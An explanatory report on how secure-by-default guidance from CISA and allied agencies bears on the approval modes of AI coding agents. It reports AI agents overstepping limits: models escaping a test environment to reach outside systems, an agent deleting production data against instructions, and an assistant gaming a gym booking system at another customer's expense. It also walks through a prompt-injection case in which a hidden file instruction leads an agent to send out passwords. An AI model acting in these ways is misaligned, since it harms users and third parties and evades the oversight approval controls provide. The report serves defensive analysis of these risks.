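# Secure-by-default principles and the approval settings of AI agents

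## Approval settings in agent products and what a default is

An AI agent product is software in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. If someone asks a chatbot why a program crashes, it replies with text and the person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent asked the same question may open the program's files, change several lines, run the tests and upload the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such systems as a language model joined to outside tools, data sources and memory, meant to operate without continuous human intervention.

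Vendors bring a person back into the process with an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. Prompting for every action would make many tasks slower than doing them by hand, so products offer several approval modes, which are settings that determine which actions need a prompt. The approval default is the mode in force when nobody has changed the settings. A user who never opens the settings gets this mode unless the operator, the organisation that deploys the product and sets policy for its users, has changed it.

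Approval settings are easiest to see in coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor all have several modes, each publicly documented.

### From a proposed action to an executed one

The model acts on the computer only through tool calls, which are text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as the terminal and a command to run there. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, checks each tool call against the approval mode and any rules the user has added, then runs the action, holds it for a person to approve, or refuses it. The result goes back to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the model makes no more tool calls.

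The order in which a harness checks permissions can determine whether a person is asked to approve a call. For developers who build their own programs on Claude Code, Anthropic documents a sequence in which the harness applies the mode before the allow rules (the user's list of pre-approved actions), and both before a callback, the developer's own code that can ask a person for approval. A permissive mode can therefore approve a call before the callback runs. In VS Code, enabling a tool makes it available to the agent but does not change the approval settings, as Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* explains.

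When the harness asks for approval, it shows the person the tool's name and inputs. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a VS Code user can then approve that single use, or approve every command that begins the same way, a whole website or a folder, either for the session or permanently. One click can therefore approve actions the agent has not yet proposed. In unattended runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the user has set up a rule or program to approve it.

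Suppose a coding agent makes 40 tool calls while fixing a fault in an online shop. Of these, 22 read files, 10 edit project files, 5 run tests, 2 contact outside servers and 1 deletes a remote database. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy, or someone may have wanted it deleted.

### Prompt injection and the sandbox

That "somebody" may be an attacker who uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. It works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a file or web page as much the same kind of text, and it cannot reliably tell an order from a quotation. The six agencies give the case of a phishing email whose text persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and they note that web search can also bring in hostile text. In the invented example, a single line in one of the 22 files could tell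 the agent to send the shop's passwords to an outside address. Reading that line does no harm until the agent makes one of its 2 outside contacts, and a person who approves that contact sees only an address and some data, not where the instruction came from.

A sandbox is a set of technical limits on the files, network addresses and systems an agent can reach. It constrains an action even after someone has approved it, whereas an approval prompt depends on that person's judgment. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex relies on the operating system to enforce its sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bwrap and seccomp on Linux), so a command that tries to write outside the project folder fails no matter why the model issued it. Sandboxes differ in what they limit. Codex keeps the network off by default, whereas the Copilot sandbox allows outbound network access by default, according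 to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. The VS Code sandbox restricts terminal commands but does not cover every other tool. A sandbox also does little to protect what is inside it: Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in.

### The common approval modes

The strictest common mode requires approval before every action. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* documents one called "Ask every time". In this mode, the example task would produce 40 prompts, more than half of them about reading files.

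Many products have a mode that lets the agent read freely but asks before changes and commands. In Claude Code this is Manual mode, where only reads run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The task's 22 reads go through, and each of the other 18 calls brings a prompt. Claude Code also has a looser variant that accepts edits to project files but still asks about most other commands, and the same task would bring 8 prompts in that mode.

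In a third design, the agent acts freely inside a sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond the boundary, which is how OpenAI describes Codex's "on-request" policy. With the network off, reads, edits and tests all run without approval, and the agent must ask 3 times, for the 2 outside contacts and the database deletion. This number depends on where the boundary lies. If the sandbox leaves the network open, none of the 40 calls crosses the boundary, and some other rule would have to catch the deletion.

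In the loosest mode, the agent acts without asking for approval. The mode is named "Allow all" in VS Code and `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code. Anthropic says to use `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments because it offers no protection against prompt injection.

| Approval mode | 22 file reads | 10 project edits | 5 test runs | 2 outside contacts | 1 database deletion | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
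| Ask before every action | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | 40 |
| Ask before changes and commands | Run | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | 18 |
| Act freely inside a sandbox (network off) | Run | Run | Run | Ask | Ask | 3 |
| Act without asking | Run | Run | Run | Run | Run | 0 |

The number of prompts measures how often an agent interrupts the user, which is only loosely related to what the agent is allowed to do. Claude Code has a mode called `dontAsk` that refuses every call that would otherwise have needed a prompt. It would also produce 0 prompts on the example task, but the database would survive, because the 18 calls that Manual mode asks about would fail unless the user had approved them in advance. Codex can also turn prompts off and keep its sandbox on, so the agent does what it can within the sandbox's limits. Most people who hear "never asks" picture an agent with no prompts and no sandbox,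 a combination that Codex offers under a flag nicknamed `--yolo`.

Some vendors now replace the person who approves actions with an automated check, a program or second model that allows or blocks an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most actions other than reads and project edits, so in the example it would review the 8 calls that run tests, contact servers or delete the database. Codex's automatic reviewer examines only requests that already need approval, which would be the 3 that cross the sandbox boundary. The products also handle refusals differently. VS Code's "Assisted permissions" refers any call the reviewing model does not approve to the user, while Claude Code normally blocks the call and gives the agent the reason, returning to user prompts only after repeated blocks.

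### Default, option, locked policy and fixed limit

People arguing about agent products often confuse four things: the mode a session starts in, the modes a user may pick, the restrictions an operator imposes, and the limits that neither user nor operator can remove.

In June 2026, Microsoft announced in the release notes for *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) that "Autopilot is now enabled by default", and the trade publication Techzine reported that this applied to all users. Autopilot was then one of VS Code's permission levels, and it let the agent act without approval for each action. Microsoft had probably made Autopilot available to everyone as an option without changing the level at which new chats begin. The release notes mention a separate setting for that starting level, and Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, a tutorial from shortly before the release, gives the level as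 "Default approvals", which shows confirmation dialogs where the settings require them.

Setting names can also be misleading. Claude Code's configuration files still call Manual mode `default`, even though interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on current versions.

Options also differ in how much effort they take to reach. A Claude Code user can switch into auto mode with a keyboard shortcut and no confirmation. To reach `bypassPermissions`, the user must have enabled it when starting the session and, the first time, must accept a warning about responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. Neither a mode's availability nor the effort needed to reach it determines which mode a session starts in.

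Several people may have a say in which mode an agent starts in. Claude Code takes its starting mode from a command-line flag if there is one, then from a settings file, and only then from the vendor's built-in value. A value of `auto` or `bypassPermissions` has no effect in a settings file that comes with a project. Otherwise, a stranger could use a code repository to set how freely the agent runs on the machine of anyone who downloads the repository.

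An operator can set the starting mode or restrict which modes are available, and only the restriction binds the user. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* makes this distinction for Codex. "Managed defaults" are starting values that users can change during a session and that Codex restores at the next launch, while "requirements" are constraints that users cannot override. Anthropic makes the same distinction. An organisation that sets Manual as the starting mode still leaves its staff free to switch to auto, and must turn auto mode off separately to prevent its use. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a similar restriction for Copilot, which lets administrators stop the software from skipping permission prompts automatically.

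Settings that an operator locks do not always take effect. Codex can fetch an operator's requirements from OpenAI's servers when a user signs in, but if it cannot reach the servers and has no valid stored copy, it runs without those requirements. An operator who wants more certainty can install the requirements on the machine itself.

A fixed limit, by contrast, applies whatever the user or operator prefers. Codex always requires approval for a tool action labeled as destructive. Claude Code's auto mode pauses and goes back to asking for approval after its second model blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total, and Anthropic describes these thresholds as "not configurable". Such limits can be narrow. Codex's rule applies only if the tool's maker attached the label. Claude Code's check on commands that would delete a home directory or other critical folder covers only two deletion commands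 and can miss some forms of them. It would not stop the agent in the example from deleting a database on another machine.

Fixed limits also last only as long as the vendor keeps them. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation listed the deletion of critical folders among the actions that no mode approves automatically. Anthropic has since added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that turns off the prompt for these deletions in `bypassPermissions` mode. The company tells users to set it only where losing everything in the environment would be acceptable.

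Of the four, the default matters most for someone who installs an agent and starts work, because it applies without any decision from them. In the invented example, it determines whether a person sees the database deletion before it happens. The six agencies advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Their advice leaves open whether the company that sells the product or the organisation that deploys it should make that choice, and it does not cover individuals who have no operator. One of the six, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has also joined partner agencies in urging software makers to ship products that are secure by default, meaning roughly that they resist common attacks out of the box at no extra charge. Vendors now choose the built-in starting mode and can change it with an update.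 Who should choose it, and under what constraint?

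## What "secure by default" means in the CISA guidance

In April 2023, CISA and nine partner agencies published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which argues that manufacturers of every kind of software should choose its starting settings and make them secure. The partners were the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, including two from New Zealand.

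Hundreds of individuals, companies and trade associations commented on the first edition, and their most common request was for more detail. The expanded edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, from October 2023, has 18 signatories. The new ones are organizations from Norway, the Czech Republic, Israel, South Korea, Japan and Singapore, and a network of incident response teams under the Organization of American States. The definition of "secure by default" barely changed, but the October edition adds several tactics that bear on approval settings.

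### The definition

CISA and its partners call a product secure by default if it is "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". "Out of the box" means before the customer has changed anything, so for an agent product this includes the default approval setting. "Prevalent" limits the definition to common attacks. The agencies also say that end users should not have to take extra steps to get this protection. They expect the product to make customers "acutely aware" that moving away from a safe default raises the chance of a compromise unless they add other protections to compensate.

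The definition allows looser settings. A coding agent that offers a mode with no approval prompts could still be secure by default, as long as sessions start in a safer mode and anyone who switches knows what protection they are giving up.

Secure by default is a form of secure by design, which means building products to reasonably protect against malicious actors gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies divide a manufacturer's security work into hardening (making the program resist attack), security features such as stronger logins, and default settings. In an agent product, the sandbox and the approval modes would count as features, and the mode a session starts in would count as a default setting. A vendor can therefore build an excellent sandbox and still not be secure by default if it ships the sandbox switched off. The agencies suggest that manufacturers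 decide what should be on through threat modelling, which means writing down what the product has to protect and from whom.

### Why the agencies put responsibility on manufacturers

The guide is based on three principles. Manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, judging themselves by what happens to customers and not only by how much they invest. They should practise "radical transparency and accountability", for example by publishing complete records of their products' vulnerabilities. Their senior executives should lead the effort, because technical staff alone cannot change what a company rewards.

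CISA and its partners want responsibility for security "upstream, with the manufacturers", mainly because millions of customers repeat work that a few manufacturers could do once. According to the agencies, manufacturers often pick defaults that make features easy to use and leave many security controls off, then publish a hardening guide that lists the changes a customer should make to be safe. Customers have to find, understand and follow the guide at their own expense, but their IT staff are often overloaded, and small organisations are short of money, time and expertise.

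This argument is strongest where nearly every customer needs the same thing. Nobody benefits from a product that ships with the same password on every unit, and the agencies want manufacturers to eliminate such passwords. The argument is weaker where customers' needs differ, as they do with agents, and the agencies make some allowance for those differences. They call customer input "critical" in balancing security against operations, and they want the customer's senior executives to decide on security tradeoffs. Read together, these passages make the manufacturer responsible for choosing the default settings and explaining the risk of changing them, while the customer decides whether to change them. A freelance developer who installs a coding agent has no senior executives to weigh that risk, so the manufacturer's choice and explanation matter more to them than to a large company.

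The agencies also describe how manufacturers should take ownership after a breach. Manufacturers sometimes explain that a breach happened because the customer had not turned on a particular feature. The agencies want manufacturers to say whether the feature would have prevented the breach and, if so, to consider making it the default at no charge. Under this approach, if the hidden instruction in the invented example had leaked the shop's passwords, the vendor would need to do more than point out that a stricter approval mode was available in the settings.

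The agencies concede that development may become more expensive, that smaller manufacturers may struggle with many of the suggestions, and that few companies could adopt the whole list at once. They ask manufacturers for a written roadmap that starts with the most critical products.

### Tactics that bear on approval settings

The closest precedent for an approval default is the advice on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Many organisations rely on administrators who have never set it up. Both editions recommend that products turn it on by default for privileged users, with the option to opt out, and keep prompting any administrator who has not enrolled. The October edition of CISA's guide adds that a product could make top-level administrators acknowledge the missing protection at every login, or disable some key features until they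 enable it. The item's title begins with "Mandate", but the text describes a default that the administrator can change.

When approval prompts are on by default, they protect a busy person who leaves the settings alone, as a default second login step does. But approval prompts require more judgment. A second login step takes a few seconds, and people know whether they are trying to log in. In a mode that asks before changes and commands, the coding task from the previous section produces 18 prompts, each requiring a separate decision.

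The October edition uses the car seat-belt chime as a model for warning people who switch a protection off. The chime repeats while the belt is unfastened, and the agencies want software to give "timely and repeated alerts" when users or administrators are in "truly unsafe states", such as running an outdated protocol with weak encryption. By that model, Claude Code's one-time warning about `bypassPermissions` would repeat for as long as the mode stayed on. Because the chime responds to the state of the belt and not to each thing the driver does, it is a good precedent for warnings about an agent's mode but a poor one for asking about each of the agent's actions.

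CISA and its partners also recommend configuration templates, which set many options at once to suit an organisation's risk appetite. Their example is a set of low, medium and high security templates, which they admit may be too simple. Approval modes already group settings in this way, and an operator could use one mode for agents working on test data and a stricter one for agents that can reach live customer records. In both editions, the agencies also ask suppliers to recommend access profiles for different roles and to display a warning when a customer departs from them. In their example, doctors can see all patient records, while a scheduler sees only what scheduling requires.

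Whether these measures work depends on what customers do with them, so the October edition recommends field tests. Manufacturers would watch customers use the product in real environments and check whether its security features perform as expected and resist real attacks. A vendor that tested approval prompts this way would learn how often people read them before clicking. The agencies also suggest that manufacturers publish some of their findings in aggregate, such as how many customers use multifactor login and how many permissions go unused. They give no example involving agents, but the share of sessions run in each approval mode would be comparable.

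Both editions recommend loosening guides in place of hardening guides. A loosening guide starts from a product that is already secure and explains in plain language which settings customers may want to relax and what risk each change brings. The agencies say security practitioners should write it. They object to hardening guides because many customers never learn that they exist, some hardening guides assume expert knowledge, and a list of weak settings can help attackers find them. When CISA later launched a series of Secure by Design alerts, it wrote that recurring breaches should lead manufacturers to make secure settings the default instead of giving customers "stronger advice".

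For the coding agent in the example, a loosening guide's entry on network access might explain that turning it on lets the agent install software packages without asking, but also that an instruction hidden in a file could then make the agent send data out without anyone seeing the request. A user who overlooks the loosening guide gets more prompts than they need, which is safer than being left exposed by overlooking a hardening guide.

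The last of these tactics concerns price. The agencies object to the "SSO tax", the extra some vendors charge for single sign-on, which lets people use one company login for many services. Some manufacturers reply that few customers ask for such features and that the features cost more to maintain. CISA and its partners answer that customers won't ask for a protection they don't understand, and that every feature costs something to maintain. Car prices include seat belts and airbags. An agent vendor that charged extra for its sandbox would not meet the definition, however good the sandbox was.

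### Cognitive burden and alert fatigue

The guide's passage on settings counts against a default that prompts constantly. CISA and its partners say in both editions that each new setting increases the "cognitive burden" on end users, and that manufacturers should weigh this burden against the business benefit. In their words, "Ideally, a setting should not exist", because the product should include the most secure option. Where customers need a choice, the default should be "broadly secure against common threats".

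The passage is about settings, so it does not strictly apply to approval prompts, but its reasoning seems to, because a person has to think about a setting once but about a prompt every time it appears. A sandbox with the network off cuts the example task from 18 prompts to 3. If it stops the same attacks, the agencies' reasoning favours the sandbox. That reasoning also counts against long menus of approval modes, whichever mode comes first.

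The other passage, found only in the October edition, comes directly after the advice on seat-belt chimes. It concerns alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. CISA and its partners write that there is "room to innovate" in warning people without causing alert fatigue, but they do not say how many warnings are too many. Since they reserve repeated alerts for truly unsafe states, a prompt before each of the 22 file reads would be hard to justify under their guidance, at least when the files hold nothing sensitive.

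Neither passage supports a vendor that removes prompts without adding another protection. The agencies ask for protection that works without a person's constant attention, and an agent with no prompts and no sandbox doesn't provide it.

### Attackers, AI makers and legal force

The doctrine is about attacks. Its definitions refer to exploitation techniques and malicious cyber actors, and a footnote in both editions defines "safety" as protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. In the example task, a hidden instruction that makes the agent leak the shop's passwords is an attack. If the agent deletes the live database after mistaking it for a test copy, the definition does not cover the loss because no attacker is involved, even though the same approval prompt might have prevented both. The case for an approval default that guards against an agent's own mistakes therefore needs support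 from another source.

The October edition states that the guide also applies to manufacturers of AI software systems and models. CISA and its partners write that some practices may need modification for AI, but that the three principles apply to all AI systems. The passage is a single paragraph that does not mention agents, approval or autonomy, and it does not appear in the April edition. A May 2025 copy of CISA's *Secure by Design* web page has a section on AI, with an item called "Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception". The six agencies published advice specifically for agents in 2026.

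The guide has no legal force. Both editions end with a disclaimer that the document "does not automatically serve as a regulatory document", and the agencies "urge", "encourage" and "recommend" throughout. They hope customers will ask hard questions before buying and manufacturers will publish evidence of what they have done. CISA's later *Secure by Design Pledge* is also voluntary and not legally binding, so a vendor that ships an agent with a loose approval default breaks no rule in any of these documents.

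### Fail-safe defaults, the older idea

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under this principle, the system refuses any request that nobody has expressly allowed. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* notes that most file permissions work this way. This guards against forgetfulness, because a colleague who needs a missing permission will soon report it, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an intruder has exploited it.

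CISA uses "default" to mean the configuration a product ships with, while Saltzer and Schroeder used it in 1975 to mean what a system does with a request that no rule covers. Agent products have both kinds of default, and one can be safe when the other is not. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses where other modes would ask, so it is fail-safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, but a user has to choose it. Codex can ship with a cautious approval default and still fail unsafely, by running without an operator's requirements when it cannot fetch them.

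The 1975 principle is also stricter about method. An automated check that allows an agent's actions unless it recognises a danger works by exclusion, so it breaks the principle even if it catches nearly every danger. It might still satisfy CISA's definition, which depends on whether common attacks succeed. But much of CISA's guide is about who should pay for protection and whether the seller or the buyer should configure it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for system designers and had no reason to discuss these questions.

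A fail-safe default refuses an action, while an approval prompt holds it and asks a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper has a closer term for the prompt, "prescript", which its glossary defines as a rule that people must follow before they get access. The rule gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed, and so discourages abuse. The paper also separates mechanisms that prevent accidents from mechanisms that stop attackers, and warns against relying on the first kind where someone may bypass them on purpose. Similarly, an approval prompt may well stop an agent from deleting the wrong database but fail against an attacker who has made a harmful request look routine.

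### The Secure by Design programme in 2025 and 2026

CISA promoted the doctrine through its Secure by Design campaign, which began with the April 2023 guide. Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that more than 250 companies had signed the campaign's pledge. Industry executives had pushed back against an earlier version of the pledge that contained firmer commitments, and companies complained that CISA was trying to regulate software security without the authority to do it. The same article reported the departure of Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the senior advisers who led the campaign. A third adviser, Jack Cable, had left at the end of the Biden administration.

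In CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*, CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency's approaches would "evolve" while it remained committed to the principles. But its capacity shrank, and SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says* reported the loss of over a thousand staff and almost $500 million in funding, though the official it cited maintained that the agency was still highly functional. In February 2026, TechCrunch's *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts* listed efforts to promote secure software development among the agency's losses from the cuts.

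CISA has nonetheless kept using the name Secure by Design. In December 2025, its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) presented it as a current initiative. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a senior CISA official linked new guidance on reporting vulnerabilities to the initiative. That month, CIS and SAFECode (2026), two bodies that publish security guidance for industry, updated their own Secure by Design guide, which has "Secure Default Configuration" as one of its six main considerations.

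The fullest recent restatement is the vulnerability review that CISA published in August 2026. CISA's notice of the review, reproduced in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, stresses Secure by Design principles. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), CISA still wants software producers to own their customers' security outcomes and to automate configuration. Help Net Security points out that the review does not explain why years of voluntary pledges have achieved less than CISA hoped. It also reports CISA's finding that 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to "stubborn weaknesses", types of flaw that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. These weaknesses are mostly coding errors, which can take years to remove from old software.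 A vendor can change a default setting in one update, so the figure is weak evidence about defaults.

CISA's future plans for secure by default are less clear. In its earlier cybersecurity strategic plan, the agency looked forward to technology products that are "secure by design and default". In October 2026 it released a new strategy, *CISA 2030*. ExecutiveGov's summary, *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*, lists guidance on software security and supply chain transparency among the strategy's aims but does not mention Secure by Design. CISA has given itself 180 days to present a plan for carrying out the strategy.

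## What government security agencies have said about AI agents

The clearest government advice on default settings for AI products dates from November 2023 and barely covers AI that takes actions. In 2026, agencies in several countries published advice on agents, much of it about human approval, but most of it was for the organisations that deploy agents rather than the companies that sell them.

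### The 2023 guidelines for AI providers

In November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, with the backing of 23 cyber security organisations (CISA, 2023). The guidelines are for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This includes vendors of agent products. The two agencies thank contributors including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which now offer coding agents.

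The agencies argue that users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge an AI system's risks, so providers should take responsibility for users' security. Where a product has settings, providers should "implement the most secure option as default". They should also explain riskier capabilities and require users to opt in to them. An agent mode with no approval prompts and no sandbox clearly counts as a riskier capability. It is less clear whether a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions also counts, and the guidelines give no test for deciding.

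They also describe the right default in two ways that can conflict, and a vendor could cite either. According to the introduction, the default should be the most secure option. Under the later heading "Make it easy for users to do the right things", the advice is that where a choice of settings is necessary, the default should be "broadly secure against common threats". For the invented task of fixing an online shop, the most secure option would probably be the mode that requires approval for all 40 actions. A sandbox with 3 approval prompts might still be broadly secure against common threats.

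Two recommendations from the UK NCSC and CISA come close to addressing approval. If an AI component can trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, the agencies want the provider to restrict what it can do, with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. Where a product sends data to an outside service, they suggest making users log in and confirm before potentially sensitive information is sent, which amounts to an approval prompt for one kind of action. That suggestion is meant for providers who build on another company's service, but the same check would give a person a chance to stop an agent from sending passwords to a stranger.

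### The May 2026 guidance and its readers

On 1 May 2026, the six agencies published the guidance that the first section used to describe agents. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as the first cyber security guidance that the "Five Eyes" allies, the agencies' five countries, have issued specifically on agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A developer whose coding agent can reach a live customer database is not following this advice, whichever approval mode the agent uses.

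The agencies divide their recommendations into four stages, each with its own main readers. The design stage is mostly for developers, and the development stage for developers and vendors. The deployment and operation stages are for vendors and operators. For a product such as Codex, one company is both developer and vendor, so all four stages apply to that company.

Developers should design agents so that one approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself. They should also build in points where a person can watch the agent, interrupt it or approve its actions. This guidance calls for approval controls but does not specify whether they should be on by default.

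At the development stage, the agencies ask developers and vendors for "fail-safe defaults" and for limits on the damage an agent can do. They also suggest that several agents should agree before an action of moderate stakes, and that a person should approve high-stakes actions as well. By that standard, approval from a second model is not enough to let an agent delete a live database, even if that model is usually right. A mode such as Claude Code's auto mode, which normally leaves the decision to a second model, would fall short. The agencies do not say that a product should start in a mode that meets the standard.

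### What "secure by default" means in the May guidance

Under the heading "Secure by default", in the guidance's stage for vendors and operators, the agencies recommend setting systems to fail safe, "requiring agents to stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios". They also recommend error handling that limits the effect of failures, and designs that let an agent keep partly working when some functions fail.

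CISA's 2023 guide uses the same phrase, "secure by default", to describe how a product is configured when it arrives. The May recommendations are mostly about how a running system behaves when something goes wrong, which is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. An operator could meet the recommendations by tightening a product's loose settings, or a vendor could meet them by shipping the product with tighter settings. The agencies do not say which should act.

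To stop when uncertain, an agent must also be able to detect its uncertainty. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn elsewhere in the guidance that training typically rewards language models for output that people rate highly, and does not teach them to identify questions beyond their knowledge. A model may therefore give a plausible wrong answer without any sign of doubt. In the shop example, an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may not escalate the decision. A rule written in advance, such as one requiring approval for every remote deletion, would catch the mistake without relying on the agent's judgment.

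### Approval before high-impact actions

For the operation stage, the agencies advise vendors and operators that agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. They recommend approval checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, with "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records" as examples (network egress means data leaving for an outside network). They also want a person to review requests to delete logs before those requests are carried out, and they suggest sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which safeguards each one needs.

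Under these recommendations, the example task would require 3 approval prompts, for the 2 outside contacts and the database deletion. A sandbox with the network off also results in 3 prompts. The agent could read files, edit the project and run tests without approval, unless the operator judged some of those actions to be high-impact.

Crowell & Moring cite a case that supports the agencies' advice that the agent should not decide when approval is needed. In spring 2026, the founder of a technology company disclosed that its agent had deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, despite standing instructions not to guess or run destructive commands. Such instructions rely on the agent to judge whether a command is destructive, whereas a checkpoint in the software can hold the command regardless of the agent's judgment.

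The agencies are also wary of permissions that stay in force without being rechecked. In one of their scenarios, an organisation deploys an agent to sort customer support requests and checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component can then use the agent's old permissions to reach account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. A user who permanently approves a command in a coding agent creates a similar risk on a small scale, because the approval still applies when a later use of the command is harmful.

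### Autonomy in stages, and the missing instruction to vendors

The agencies recommend that organisations give agents more access and autonomy in phases, as operators and users come to understand the product's limits, and reduce both after failures. This suggests starting in a cautious mode. If a product starts in a loose mode, an organisation would have to tighten the settings before beginning the first phase, and someone who installs the product alone may never learn about the phased approach.

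The agencies' advice on high-impact actions is the closest they come to recommending an approval default, but they don't tell vendors which approval mode to ship. Because the advice is for both vendors and operators, a vendor could claim to follow it by offering a mode that asks for approval before such actions and leaving customers to turn it on. An operator who assumed the vendor had already turned it on would end up with no approval step.

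The agencies also do not discuss what happens when people tire of approving agents' actions, although they note that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said the guidance helps organisations "anticipate, assess, and mitigate" the risks of agents. It listed limits on autonomy and strong oversight but did not mention default settings.

The earlier advice still applies despite the omission. The agencies want organisations to apply Secure by Design to agents, and their further reading includes the 2023 AI guidelines, which recommend secure defaults for AI systems in general.

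### Two Australian notices

Australia's agency followed the joint guidance with two short notices about incidents. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a test in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment while trying to complete a benchmark of hacking ability. They did this partly through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and the agency notes that the test does not reflect normal use.

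The Australian agency's notice tells businesses and government to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, set clear approval points for riskier activities and increase autonomy only as their confidence grows. The agency calls this a "Secure-by-Design approach". In CISA's 2023 guide, secure by design is mainly the manufacturer's job, but most of the steps on the Australian list fall to the organisation that adopts the agent. The Australian agency also recommends several overlapping controls. The incident shows why approval prompts need this support, since models that can break out of a test environment may find routes that no prompt covers.

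In the second notice, published on 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. No attacker was involved. The agency treats the case as an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its stated goal by a shortcut that conflicts with what the person wanted.

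The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially when those actions may affect other people or outside services. It advises the makers of websites and online services to secure their software against agents that look for weaknesses. It asks nothing of the company that made the assistant, so customers must work out which setting gives them the recommended review. CISA and its partners wanted to move this kind of burden to manufacturers in 2023. The agency says it will publish more guidance for individuals.

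### Singapore's framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has more practical detail on approval than the security agencies' publications, although it comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is not a security agency. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. According to Conventus Law, a government minister launched the first version in January 2026. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

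IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments or permanent deletions, and behaviour unusual for the agent. Users can add their own limits, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects the action. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor can be reached or the agent attempts something that no policy covers.

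Unlike the six agencies, IMDA treats approval fatigue as a problem to measure. Its framework asks deploying organisations, rather than vendors, to track how often people reject or change an agent's proposed actions and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections or very short response times may mean that people are approving without reading. Neither is proof, since a reliable agent would also give people little to reject. Vendors could collect similar figures across all their customers.

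In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

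OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps, launched with limited security controls, and IMDA describes its configuration as "permissive by default". The authority advises deployers to tighten the settings, avoid installing OpenClaw on devices that hold sensitive data, and test whether the approval step works. This advice fits what CISA and its partners call a hardening guide, which helps only the deployers who find it.

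Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, is stricter by default. It reads files freely but requires approval to edit files, run commands or contact the network. Approval to edit lasts for one session, but approval of a command is permanent for that command or project. In the example task, the 22 reads would run without prompts, and a single approval would apparently cover the 10 edits. Permanent approval of commands carries the risk the six agencies describe, although CodeBuddy can ask again when a command looks suspicious. Users and organisations can choose a looser or stricter default for each project. IMDA presents this as one company's practice and does not require other vendors to follow it.

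### The October 2026 practices

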